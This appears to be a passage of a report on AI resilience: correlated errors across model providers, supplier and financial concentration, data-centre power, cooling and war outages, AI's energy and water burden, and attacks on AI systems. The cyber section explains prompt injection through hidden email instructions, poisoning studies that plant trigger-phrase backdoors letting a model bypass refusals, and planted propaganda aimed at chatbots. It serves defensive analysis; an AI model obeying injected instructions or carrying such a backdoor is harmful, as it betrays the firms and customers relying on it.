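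Other tasks give a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems and often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting gave less than half the improvement expected from independent failures, and no group of models beat the best single one. Human programmers also make overlapping errors. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programs that people had written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

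In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how this could affect a financial market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how far the models' behaviour moved together, apart from their sensible responses to mispricing. Pairs of more capable models moved together more, and it made no significant difference whether one company had built both. Because the models move together, the variance of their average behaviour can't fall below a floor, however many of them trade. This floor plays the same part as bp in the formula for two suppliers, and in these scenarios it was about half the variance of a single model.

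In simulated markets, AI models brought prices closer to true value as long as their information was accurate. When every model read the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. But each market contained only one family of models, so the simulation didn't test whether mixing providers would have helped.

However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, across 62 tasks, while the weaker models correlated at about 0.90 with one another. This is one pair on a small set of tasks, but it is a reason for a firm to measure the correlation between its own two models on its own work instead of assuming it.

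On balance, a second model from another company protects a firm reasonably well against outages but only weakly against wrong answers. It can still help when only one provider's model is at fault, for example when an update quietly makes that model worse and the two start to disagree. To catch mistakes that models share, a firm needs a different kind of check, such as fixed rules, trained staff or cases with known answers.

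### Losing a supplier that still works

A customer can lose a supplier even when the supplier's servers are working. Anthropic sought assurances from the US government that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from its contracts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

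In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

A second supplier works well against this kind of loss, because the decision names one company and b is close to zero. But the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that runs its own model for customers can influence it, so the same reasoning could apply to other suppliers. To prepare for that, a contractor would have to ask its second supplier about its terms of use as well as its reliability.

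Financial trouble is a more likely shared cause of disruption. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. In late November, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a model developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Each company's accounts then look healthy partly because of money from the other. The Bank also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected.

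If it doesn't, lenders could withdraw from chip makers, clouds and model developers at the same time, and a firm with two suppliers might find both raising prices or closing products. A new owner could run the data centres, so users would probably face months of disruption rather than a sudden blackout. Size should help. AWS brought in $46 billion of Amazon's roughly $202 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Amazon has other income to fall back on, unlike a company that sells only AI. The analyst John Dinsdale told Haranas that many newer cloud companies would struggle to make a profit and that consolidation would follow. A financial shock could therefore leave fewer suppliers.

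### What assessors can check

A firm's register is useful for estimating b only if it lists the cloud, and ideally the region, that each supplier relies on. An assessor can then look for anything shared by two suppliers that the firm regards as alternatives. A supervisor that collects registers from a whole sector can also count how many firms rely on the same company, which no single firm can see.

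A switching test gives better evidence. The firm sends a day's real work to the second supplier at full volume and records how long the change took, what it cost and how many answers differed. An exit test covers a permanent departure and takes longer, since the firm has to move its data, rewrite instructions tuned to the old model and recheck the results. A firm that has done only a switching test may be able to survive a supplier's outage but not its bankruptcy.

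Neither test shows what happens when everyone switches at once. Twenty banks could each name the same second supplier and pass their own tests when demand is normal. If their shared first supplier failed, the second might not have the capacity to serve them all. Only a joint stress test would show this. The Bank of England's 2027 exercise, which concerns advanced cyberattacks, could include the sudden loss of a major model provider.

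Governments have also started to supervise the suppliers directly. The UK Treasury named one subsidiary each of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four "critical third parties", and oversight of them began on 13 July 2026. They must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed, particularly during major incidents. In the EU, the financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical suppliers under DORA in November 2025. The 19 suppliers on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

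Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's first list or among the UK's first four, although Google and Microsoft, which were designated, also supply models. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) notes that the law sets no limit on the number of designations, so the UK could add them. The case for adding them depends on how many firms could no longer serve their customers without a given model, which a sector's registers should record.

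Official oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, so a hospital that uses the same cloud can't assume that the regulators have checked its arrangements. The FCA notes that designation isn't the same as authorisation, and firms are still accountable for their suppliers. Buyers may also treat designation as a mark of quality and move to the designated companies, which would increase the concentration that led to oversight.

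### Open-weight models as a remedy

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A firm that holds a copy doesn't lose it when the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or has an outage. The copy also stays the same until the firm decides to change it, so the developer can't degrade it with an unannounced update.

A less reliable backup of this kind can protect a firm better than a more reliable one. In the earlier example, two hosted suppliers are each down 1% of the time with b = 10%, and the firm has neither for nine and a half hours a year. Suppose the firm instead backs up its first supplier with an open-weight model on its own computers. Its small technical team keeps the model running only 95% of the time, but the model shares nothing with the first supplier. Both are then down for 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of the time, or about four hours and 20 minutes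 a year. The backup is down five times as much as a second hosted supplier would be, but it cuts the time without service by more than half.

There is some evidence that open-weight models also make different mistakes from commercial ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of open-weight models and leading commercial models. Adding five open-weight judges to six commercial ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset and from 2.0 to 3.1 on another. But the open-weight models were small, and right only about two-thirds of the time on the first dataset. A majority vote of the mixed panel was 91.5% accurate there, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the second dataset, which concerned safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

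Some of that independence may exist because open-weight models are weaker. Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both found that models behave more alike as they get better, so an open-weight model good enough to replace a leading commercial one may share more of its blind spots. A popular open-weight model can also create its own concentration risk. If thousands of firms run the same download and someone finds a flaw in it, nobody can repair all the copies at once, whereas a hosting company can update its model for every customer the same day.

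Open-weight models still leave a firm dependent on chips, and on the cloud if it rents its computers. They suit a firm that has the staff to run them and has rehearsed doing so. A firm without that staff is probably safer with a large supplier and a simpler fallback.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing number is b for AI providers. Anyone could estimate it if providers published the date, length and cause of every serious outage in the detail that Amazon gave for October 2025. If one in ten of a provider's outages had a cause that also affected its main competitor, a record of 50 outages would contain about five such cases. If the record contained none, b would probably be below about 6%, and buying from two providers would look much better than it does now.

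Assessing fragility would also require comparing large suppliers with the real alternative, which for most firms is a small team running its own machines. Nobody can judge whether a cloud provider's 14-hour outage is bad without knowing how many hours its customers would have lost running their own systems. If they would have lost more, reducing concentration for its own sake would make most of them worse off.

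The remaining disagreement is about society's losses when many firms stop at once, and a joint exercise could measure part of them. Supervisors could tell the largest banks to treat one model provider as unavailable for two days, then count the payments that fail and the customers who can't find another bank. If the failures stayed within the banks' tolerances, reliance on a few suppliers would be acceptable, at least for that service. If the banks all turned to the same second supplier and overwhelmed it, there would be a strong case for requiring spare capacity or a fallback that doesn't use AI.

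## Environmental resilience: energy, water and climate as conditions and costs of AI

A bank with two model providers still needs at least one of them to have electricity and working cooling. AI depends on power, water and tolerable temperatures, and losing any of them can stop it. AI also uses power and water that other people depend on, and adds to the emissions that warm the climate. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the other, though people often conflate them. A data centre that runs on coal power may almost never go down if it has two grid connections and a full tank of diesel, while one that runs on solar panels alone would lose power every evening.

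The three views of resilience differ on AI's dependence on energy and water and the burden it places on others. If resilience is a property of the system, dependence counts only to the extent that the system includes the data centre building and its generators. The continuity view counts dependence fully, since UK rules already make banks map the facilities behind each service. But it leaves out the burden on others, because neighbours who share a data centre's grid or river are not its customers. Only the view that resilience is a capacity of society covers both, since a region with little power or water to spare copes worse with the next drought.

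The burden AI places on energy, water and climate belongs under resilience when someone can specify who becomes less able to cope, and with what. Some hold that this burden is a matter of sustainability and should keep that name. Sustainability concerns whether an activity can continue without using up what it and others need, while resilience concerns what happens in a disruption. Keeping the terms apart usually makes sense, because otherwise a company could buy wind power and advertise its resilience even though its building relied on a single power cable.

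### The Virginia grid

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

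The data centres switched to backup power, as their owners had intended. Some also had controls that move the site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and keep it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third fault came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

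Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, which can damage equipment. In this case, the loss of demand protected the data centres but disturbed the grid for everyone else. The rise was small and operators corrected it, but planners had prepared for the sudden loss of power stations, not of customers.

It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, reported that a mechanical failure on another 230,000-volt line caused data centres to drop 2,970 MW of load. The resulting rise in voltage caused a second group, totalling 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, its largest such event, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. A PJM official said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed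 connected through such an ordinary fault.

Six days earlier, the US energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable rules for such customers by 31 December 2026. These rules won't include the most relevant requirement, that data centres ride through brief faults. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. The accounts of both incidents cover data centres in general and don't separate AI from other computing.

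### Heat and failed backups

Heat can make redundant equipment fail together because it strains every unit at once. On 19 July 2022, during extraordinarily hot weather, several redundant cooling systems failed at the same time at a data centre in London. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) records that engineers shut down part of the site to protect the machines. They repaired the cooling about four hours later, but most services took another 14 hours to return. The affected services included one that runs customers' AI models.

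An average failure rate can understate how often cooling units fail together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of two units fails on 0.5% of ordinary days and on 20% of the year's five hottest days, or about 0.77% of days overall. An engineer who used that average and treated the units as independent would expect both to be out about once in 47 years. But on each of the hottest days there is a 4% chance that both fail, so both would actually be out about once in five years. If a warmer climate brought ten such days a year, this would happen about once in two and a half years with the same equipment.

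Power faults can also cause overheating. Google Cloud (2026) traced nearly 15 hours of disruption in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop. One backup power system failed to take over, a controller for the chillers went offline, and the pumps that circulate cold water didn't restart. The second cooling system was out of use because of construction work, and the hall reached 44°C.

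In October a routine generator test at another data centre in London found problems, and staff disconnected one of the site's two power feeds for repair, which left it dependent on the other. Six days later, on 20 October, an underground cable fault cut the remaining feed. The generators never received a signal to start because of a flaw in their control software, which was still detecting voltage on the disconnected feed. The batteries ran out within minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours. The outage also affected the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales.

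The number of data centres facing such hazards is less certain than a widely repeated figure of 79% suggests. The figure comes from a June 2026 study of 97 data-centre markets by First Street, a climate analytics firm. The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026) reports that 79% of the world's data-centre capacity faces elevated risk from hazards such as floods, extreme winds and wildfires. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), an advocacy report, gives 79% as the share of markets, and the two shares would differ if large markets are safer than small ones. Either way, the figure measures exposure, and a well-built site in a flood zone may never flood. Weather is also not the main cause of outages, since *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mostly to software bugs, hardware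 limits and cooling problems.

### War damage in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran struck Gulf states in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks. AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The American Security Project counts all three as struck. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

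AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are meant not to fail together. Customers can keep copies of their data in two zones, which protects them well against a burst pipe or a local power cut. In Bahrain, one zone failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

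Most customers recovered because they had moved to other regions or had backups there. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS will not give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027, so these customers' services proved far more resilient than the region. Any firm that kept its only copy of a specially trained model in Bahrain would have lost it, however reliable the model was. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, officials in the Emirates have hinted at building data centres underground. That would make each site more robust but would be expensive, whereas keeping a copy of the data on another continent is cheap where the law allows it.

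### The burden on power and water

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the most widely used estimates of electricity demand. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, raises the projection to 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75% of the increase to sites built for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These totals cover all data centre uses, including email and video.

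AI has become much more efficient, but its electricity use is still rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, while world demand grew by 3%. At AI-focused sites the rise was 50%, according to Enlit World, even though the energy needed per task has been falling at least tenfold a year. More people use AI, and agents take many more steps than a chatbot answering a question.

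Grids can fail locally even if data centres use only 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA found that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids can now supply at their peak, though it doesn't expect all of them to be built. Resilience is better measured by how much spare supply a region would have on its worst day, which annual totals don't show.

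AI depends on water for cooling and can also reduce the supply available to others. The American Security Project gives a figure of about 110 million gallons a year for cooling a medium-sized data centre and up to 5 million gallons a day for larger ones. It also cites a projection that data centres in Texas will increase their water use from 49 billion gallons in 2025 to as much as 399 billion in 2030, or 6.6% of the state's total. The 2030 figure is an upper limit that assumes an eightfold rise in five years. In a drought, a town and a data centre on the same supply would both run short.

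### What one answer costs

Two companies published environmental figures in 2025 for a single use of their models. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the text prompt with median energy use in Google's Gemini apps. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Mistral AI, 2025) covers a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text, from the French developer's assistant, Le Chat.

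| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | Not published |
| Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml |
| What it includes | AI chips, supporting computers, idle machines and cooling; making the hardware, for emissions | Computing, and making the hardware |
| What it leaves out | Training, outside networks, users' devices, water used by power stations | Users' devices; training, which Mistral reports separately |
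| Who checked it | Google's own staff did the study | Two consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it |

Mistral's reported emissions are 38 times Google's and its reported water use 173 times, but these ratios don't show how much the models themselves differ, because the answers may differ in length and the companies counted different things. Google reports that a narrower method, which counts only the active AI chips, would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt instead of 0.24. Google also counts the clean electricity it buys under contract, which lowers its reported emissions. On a grid that emits 400 g per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.1 g, three times Google's total. Mistral had to estimate the impact of making its chips because reliable data were lacking.

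Neither number is a good guide to the load on a grid. A billion of Google's median prompts a day would use less than 0.09 TWh a year, out of the 485 TWh that data centres use. The rest goes to other computing, training and heavier uses such as agents and video. A median also doesn't show how much energy unusually heavy prompts use. Mistral's totals for its Large 2 model are more useful here. Training and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

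### Spare capacity costs energy

Idle machines account for about a tenth of the 0.24 watt-hours Google reports per prompt. They help keep the service running when other machines fail, so a company could report less energy per prompt by keeping fewer of them, but its service would be less resilient. When a London zone failed in October 2026, its traffic overloaded the two zones that were still working, and some customers tried to move but could not for lack of capacity.

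A system can survive the loss of one zone only if the others can carry the whole load. The extra servers and power this requires fall as the number of zones rises. In the table, users need 100 servers' worth of work, and an idle server draws 30% as much power as a busy one, which is an illustrative assumption.

| Zones | Servers needed | Extra electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 30% |
| 3 | 150 | 15% |
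| 5 | 125 | 7.5% |

Manufacturing the extra servers also produces emissions. A firm can save electricity by leaving a backup switched off, but then it has to wait for the backup to start.

Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues (2023), in *GResilience*, proposed a method for weighing recovery against its environmental cost. They treat "greenness" and resilience as separate properties. Their test case is a robot arm that works beside a person and sorts objects on a conveyor belt by colour. If the lights fail, the arm starts to drop or misplace objects, and someone or something has to choose a way to recover. The method scores each option on its running time, its emissions and the number of human interactions it needs:

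S = w₁ · c · T + (1 − c) · (w₂ · H + w₃ · C).

T is higher for faster options, C for options with lower emissions, and H rises with human involvement. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each matters, and c is the AI model's confidence, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the arm can relearn the colours in dim light in 10 minutes, with 200 g of emissions and 2 human interactions. Alternatively, a worker can guide it for 30 minutes, with 50 g and 20 interactions. The table gives the scores after dividing each measure by the larger of its two values and weighting the measures equally.

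| | Arm relearns alone | Worker guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Score at c = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Score at c = 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Score at c = 0.5, if human work counts as a cost | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The choice changes at a confidence of about 0.71. Emissions therefore matter less the more confident the model is, which is strange because a model can be confident and wrong. A larger problem, shown in the last row, is that the proposal treats human involvement inconsistently. The formula rewards it, presumably because a person's work adds little to the arm's emissions. Rimawi and colleagues also offer a second version, a game between a player who wants speed and one who wants low emissions, which penalizes it. If the formula penalizes it too, relearning alone scores best at every level of confidence. The proposal includes a plan for experiments but no results, and it covers the emissions from recovering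 but not from keeping spare capacity ready.

An impact tolerance gives the firm a simpler rule, which is to pick the option with the lowest emissions that stays within the tolerance. A service that can be down for four hours can leave its backup switched off until it is needed, but a payment service that can be down for only two minutes has to keep its backup running and accept the extra electricity use.

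### Checking the figures

Annex XI of the EU AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and they may base the estimate on the computing resources used. The wording doesn't specify whether the figure should cover training, use or both. Regulators can ask for the document, but providers don't have to publish it. Most open-weight models under free licences are exempt.

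A separate EU scheme, adopted in 2024, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use, reused heat and share of renewable power to a European database each year. The public sees only combined figures, not those of each site. One indicator divides a site's total energy use by the energy its computers use. It shows waste in cooling but not in computing, so a site full of idle servers can score well.

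Outside review adds confidence to a life-cycle assessment, which follows a product from raw materials to disposal. Reviewers check whether the data, boundaries and calculations fit the stated method. The international standard ISO 14044 requires a review panel before a company publicly claims that its product is environmentally better than a rival's. Mistral's reviewers could therefore vouch for Mistral's figures but not for a comparison with Google's.

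ISSA 5000, a new international standard for the assurance of company-wide sustainability reports, applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It allows two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the assessor reports having found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and supports a positive opinion that the report is sound. Neither would verify a per-prompt figure that a company published elsewhere.

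All these tools measure the burden over months or years. To judge whether a data centre would keep running through a heatwave, a customer needs a record of tests under load, with some equipment deliberately out of service. After its October outage, Google ran a test in which the generators took over the site's full critical load. Grid operators need a model of how the site responds to a brief voltage drop, and NERC recommends requiring one before a site connects.

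### Harm earlier in the supply chain

In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that assurance is only "partially effective" while it ignores what happens before anyone uses a system. The usual assurance tools cover harm at the point of use, mostly to individuals, but much of the harm happens earlier and affects groups or the environment. An assessor could therefore certify a system as ethical even though making it had polluted a river or relied on exploited workers.

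Thomas and colleagues give examples from the AI supply chain, starting with mining. More than 70% of the world's cobalt mining is in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 40,000 or more of the workers are children, some as young as six. Chip production uses water and leaves chemical waste, companies outsource the labelling of training data to low-income countries, and training uses large amounts of energy. Thomas and colleagues find that transparency about supply chains is largely missing, although transparency is a stated goal of 261 tools in an OECD database.

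Laptops and search engines involve the same mines and factories as AI, so this is arguably a matter for supply-chain assurance in general. Thomas and colleagues agree that AI shouldn't have a separate system. They want to adapt methods from other industries, including impact assessments, reporting and audits, sustainable investing and certification. They note that AI adds problems of its own, such as the energy used in training and models that many companies adapt and resell. They also concede that most of these methods are immature or poorly applied in AI, and cite the failures of Facebook's human rights assessment of its algorithm in Myanmar as a warning.

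Their argument succeeds against broad claims. Calling an AI system "ethical" or "sustainable" is a claim about its whole history, which a test of its outputs can't support. The argument is weaker against narrow claims. A bias audit that reports only on bias doesn't need to examine cobalt mining, and neither does the assurance case for a drone that must stay away from a motorway. Child labour isn't a question of resilience just because it occurs in the supply chain, though a company that traced its cobalt would also learn which mines and countries its chips depend on. Mistral's study went further up the chain than Google's by also estimating how much scarce material each answer uses up, at 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent. That figure covers mineral depletion, not the conditions of the people who mine the minerals.

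## Cyber resilience: can resistance to attack and manipulation be shown?

Attackers adapt to an operator's precautions, unlike heatwaves and cable faults. Standards bodies and security testers generally assume that assessors can still test an AI system's resistance to attack and certify the result, as they do for payment cards. The opposing view is that a certificate covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and that attackers who meet a defence will look for a way round it. On this view, an organisation can prove only that it could limit the damage from a successful attack and recover.

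The disagreement affects what a buyer pays for. An insurer that trusts certificates would choose the model with the best test results and let it handle customers' emails and payments, while one that doubts them would restrict what the model can access, assuming that someone will eventually take control of it.

### Three ways to steer an AI system

Suppose the insurer's AI agent reads emails from customers and prepares payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email attachment, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the insurer. The attacker doesn't need to break into the insurer's computers, because the agent already reads emails from outside the company.

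In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with some of the text used to train a model, so that the finished model has a hidden flaw. The flaw may be a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger phrase.

An attacker can also plant false articles on the web. A chatbot may find them when it searches for an answer, or a developer may collect them as training data. Even if the software works as designed, it can still cause harm when a reader believes the answer.

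In principle, data poisoning should be easier to defend against than hidden instructions, and resistance to it should be easier to show. An attacker who hides instructions can study the finished product and keep trying until something works. Someone who poisons training data has to choose the documents before training, and the developer can inspect both the data and the model afterwards, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

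### Hidden instructions

Software developers have dealt with a similar problem. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, he urges developers to treat a model as a "confusable deputy", a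 component that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority, and to limit what a compromised output can do. Mitchell (2025) reports in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* that the agency fears that developers who expect a fix like the one for SQL injection could cause major data breaches.

Some arithmetic supports the NCSC's caution. Suppose testers send the insurer's agent 300 emails with hidden instructions, and none works. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time, so the result can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of success, the testers would need about 17,500 failed attacks in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of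 instruction they tried.

The insurer can make a stronger claim about how much damage an attack could do. It could let the agent read any email but have separate payment software enforce three fixed rules: payments go only to accounts already on file, none exceeds £200, and no more than 50 go out each day. Whatever an attacker writes, the agent can't pay out more than £10,000 a day. If staff check the payments every evening, they can limit the loss to that amount. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard. An assessor can test it by replacing the model with a program that always requests the worst payment it can, so the result doesn't depend on how inventive the testers are.

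The limit covers only payments. If the agent can look up customers' records and also send replies, an attacker may extract the records without moving any money. Shelby attributes the danger to this combination of untrusted input and the ability to act. Staff who approve larger payments by hand may also believe a misleading summary from the agent. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, so managers will want to relax the rules after a few months without incidents.

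### How few poisoned documents suffice

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so the attack would get harder as models grew. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much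 clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

They found the same pattern at a later stage, when developers fine-tune a model on example conversations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed the request. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, and they did about as well on standard tests of ability. A buyer's acceptance test would probably miss such a flaw, because the buyer doesn't know the phrase.

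The result doesn't show that anyone could do this to a leading commercial model. The models were small by current standards, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. Evidence from other researchers on this question is inconclusive. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed in.

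Recovery also depends on when the poisoning happened. If the bad examples entered during refinement, the developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. If they were in the original training text, every later version may have the flaw. A fallback model from another company may not help, since developers train on much of the same public web text.

### Planted articles and the choice of questions

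The best-known case of planted content is the Pravda network (separate from the older site Pravda.ru), a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) concluded that the network's real audience was AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, had already called this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran tests a month after NewsGuard published its audit, and their paper *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

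| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each raised in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots accepted the network's claims than on how often they linked to it. Much of the difference in acceptance probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard raised each claim three times, as a neutral user, as a user who assumed it was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. It asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise.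 Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites a chatbot to check the claim.

NewsGuard's headline rate combines answers to neutral, leading and malicious questions, so it can't be compared directly with the rate for neutral questions alone. In a hypothetical case where chatbots repeated a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 35% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malicious ones, the average would be 33%, but a curious user asking neutral questions would get the claim only once in 20 questions.

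NewsGuard also scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Differences in the questions don't fully explain the different results. NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four chatbots still repeated the false story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues included the same question and found little support for false claims overall. They tested fewer chatbots, and by then reporters had covered NewsGuard's findings, so a chatbot searching the web may have found more corrections.

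Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Their figures fit this explanation. Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to the network in 96 answers, while obscure claims that closely matched the network's stories produced 20 links in 160. But Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with links. Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of answers, without linking to the network. A buyer would therefore learn little about either product from an audit that averaged results across chatbots.

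A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can look for voids and fill them. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network isn't doing this, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the topic. Their test was also small. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that rates websites for disinformation risk, instead built every question from a void. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of them. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers, and Claude did so in 28%. These rates describe the worst topics, such as whether Russia captured a particular village, which most users will rarely ask about.

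The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Planted articles and data voids don't explain this pattern well. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, and the answers were generally factual. The rate didn't rise before the vote, and a similar gap appeared in Sweden. The likeliest cause is how the assistants search in Russian. An auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the exposure.

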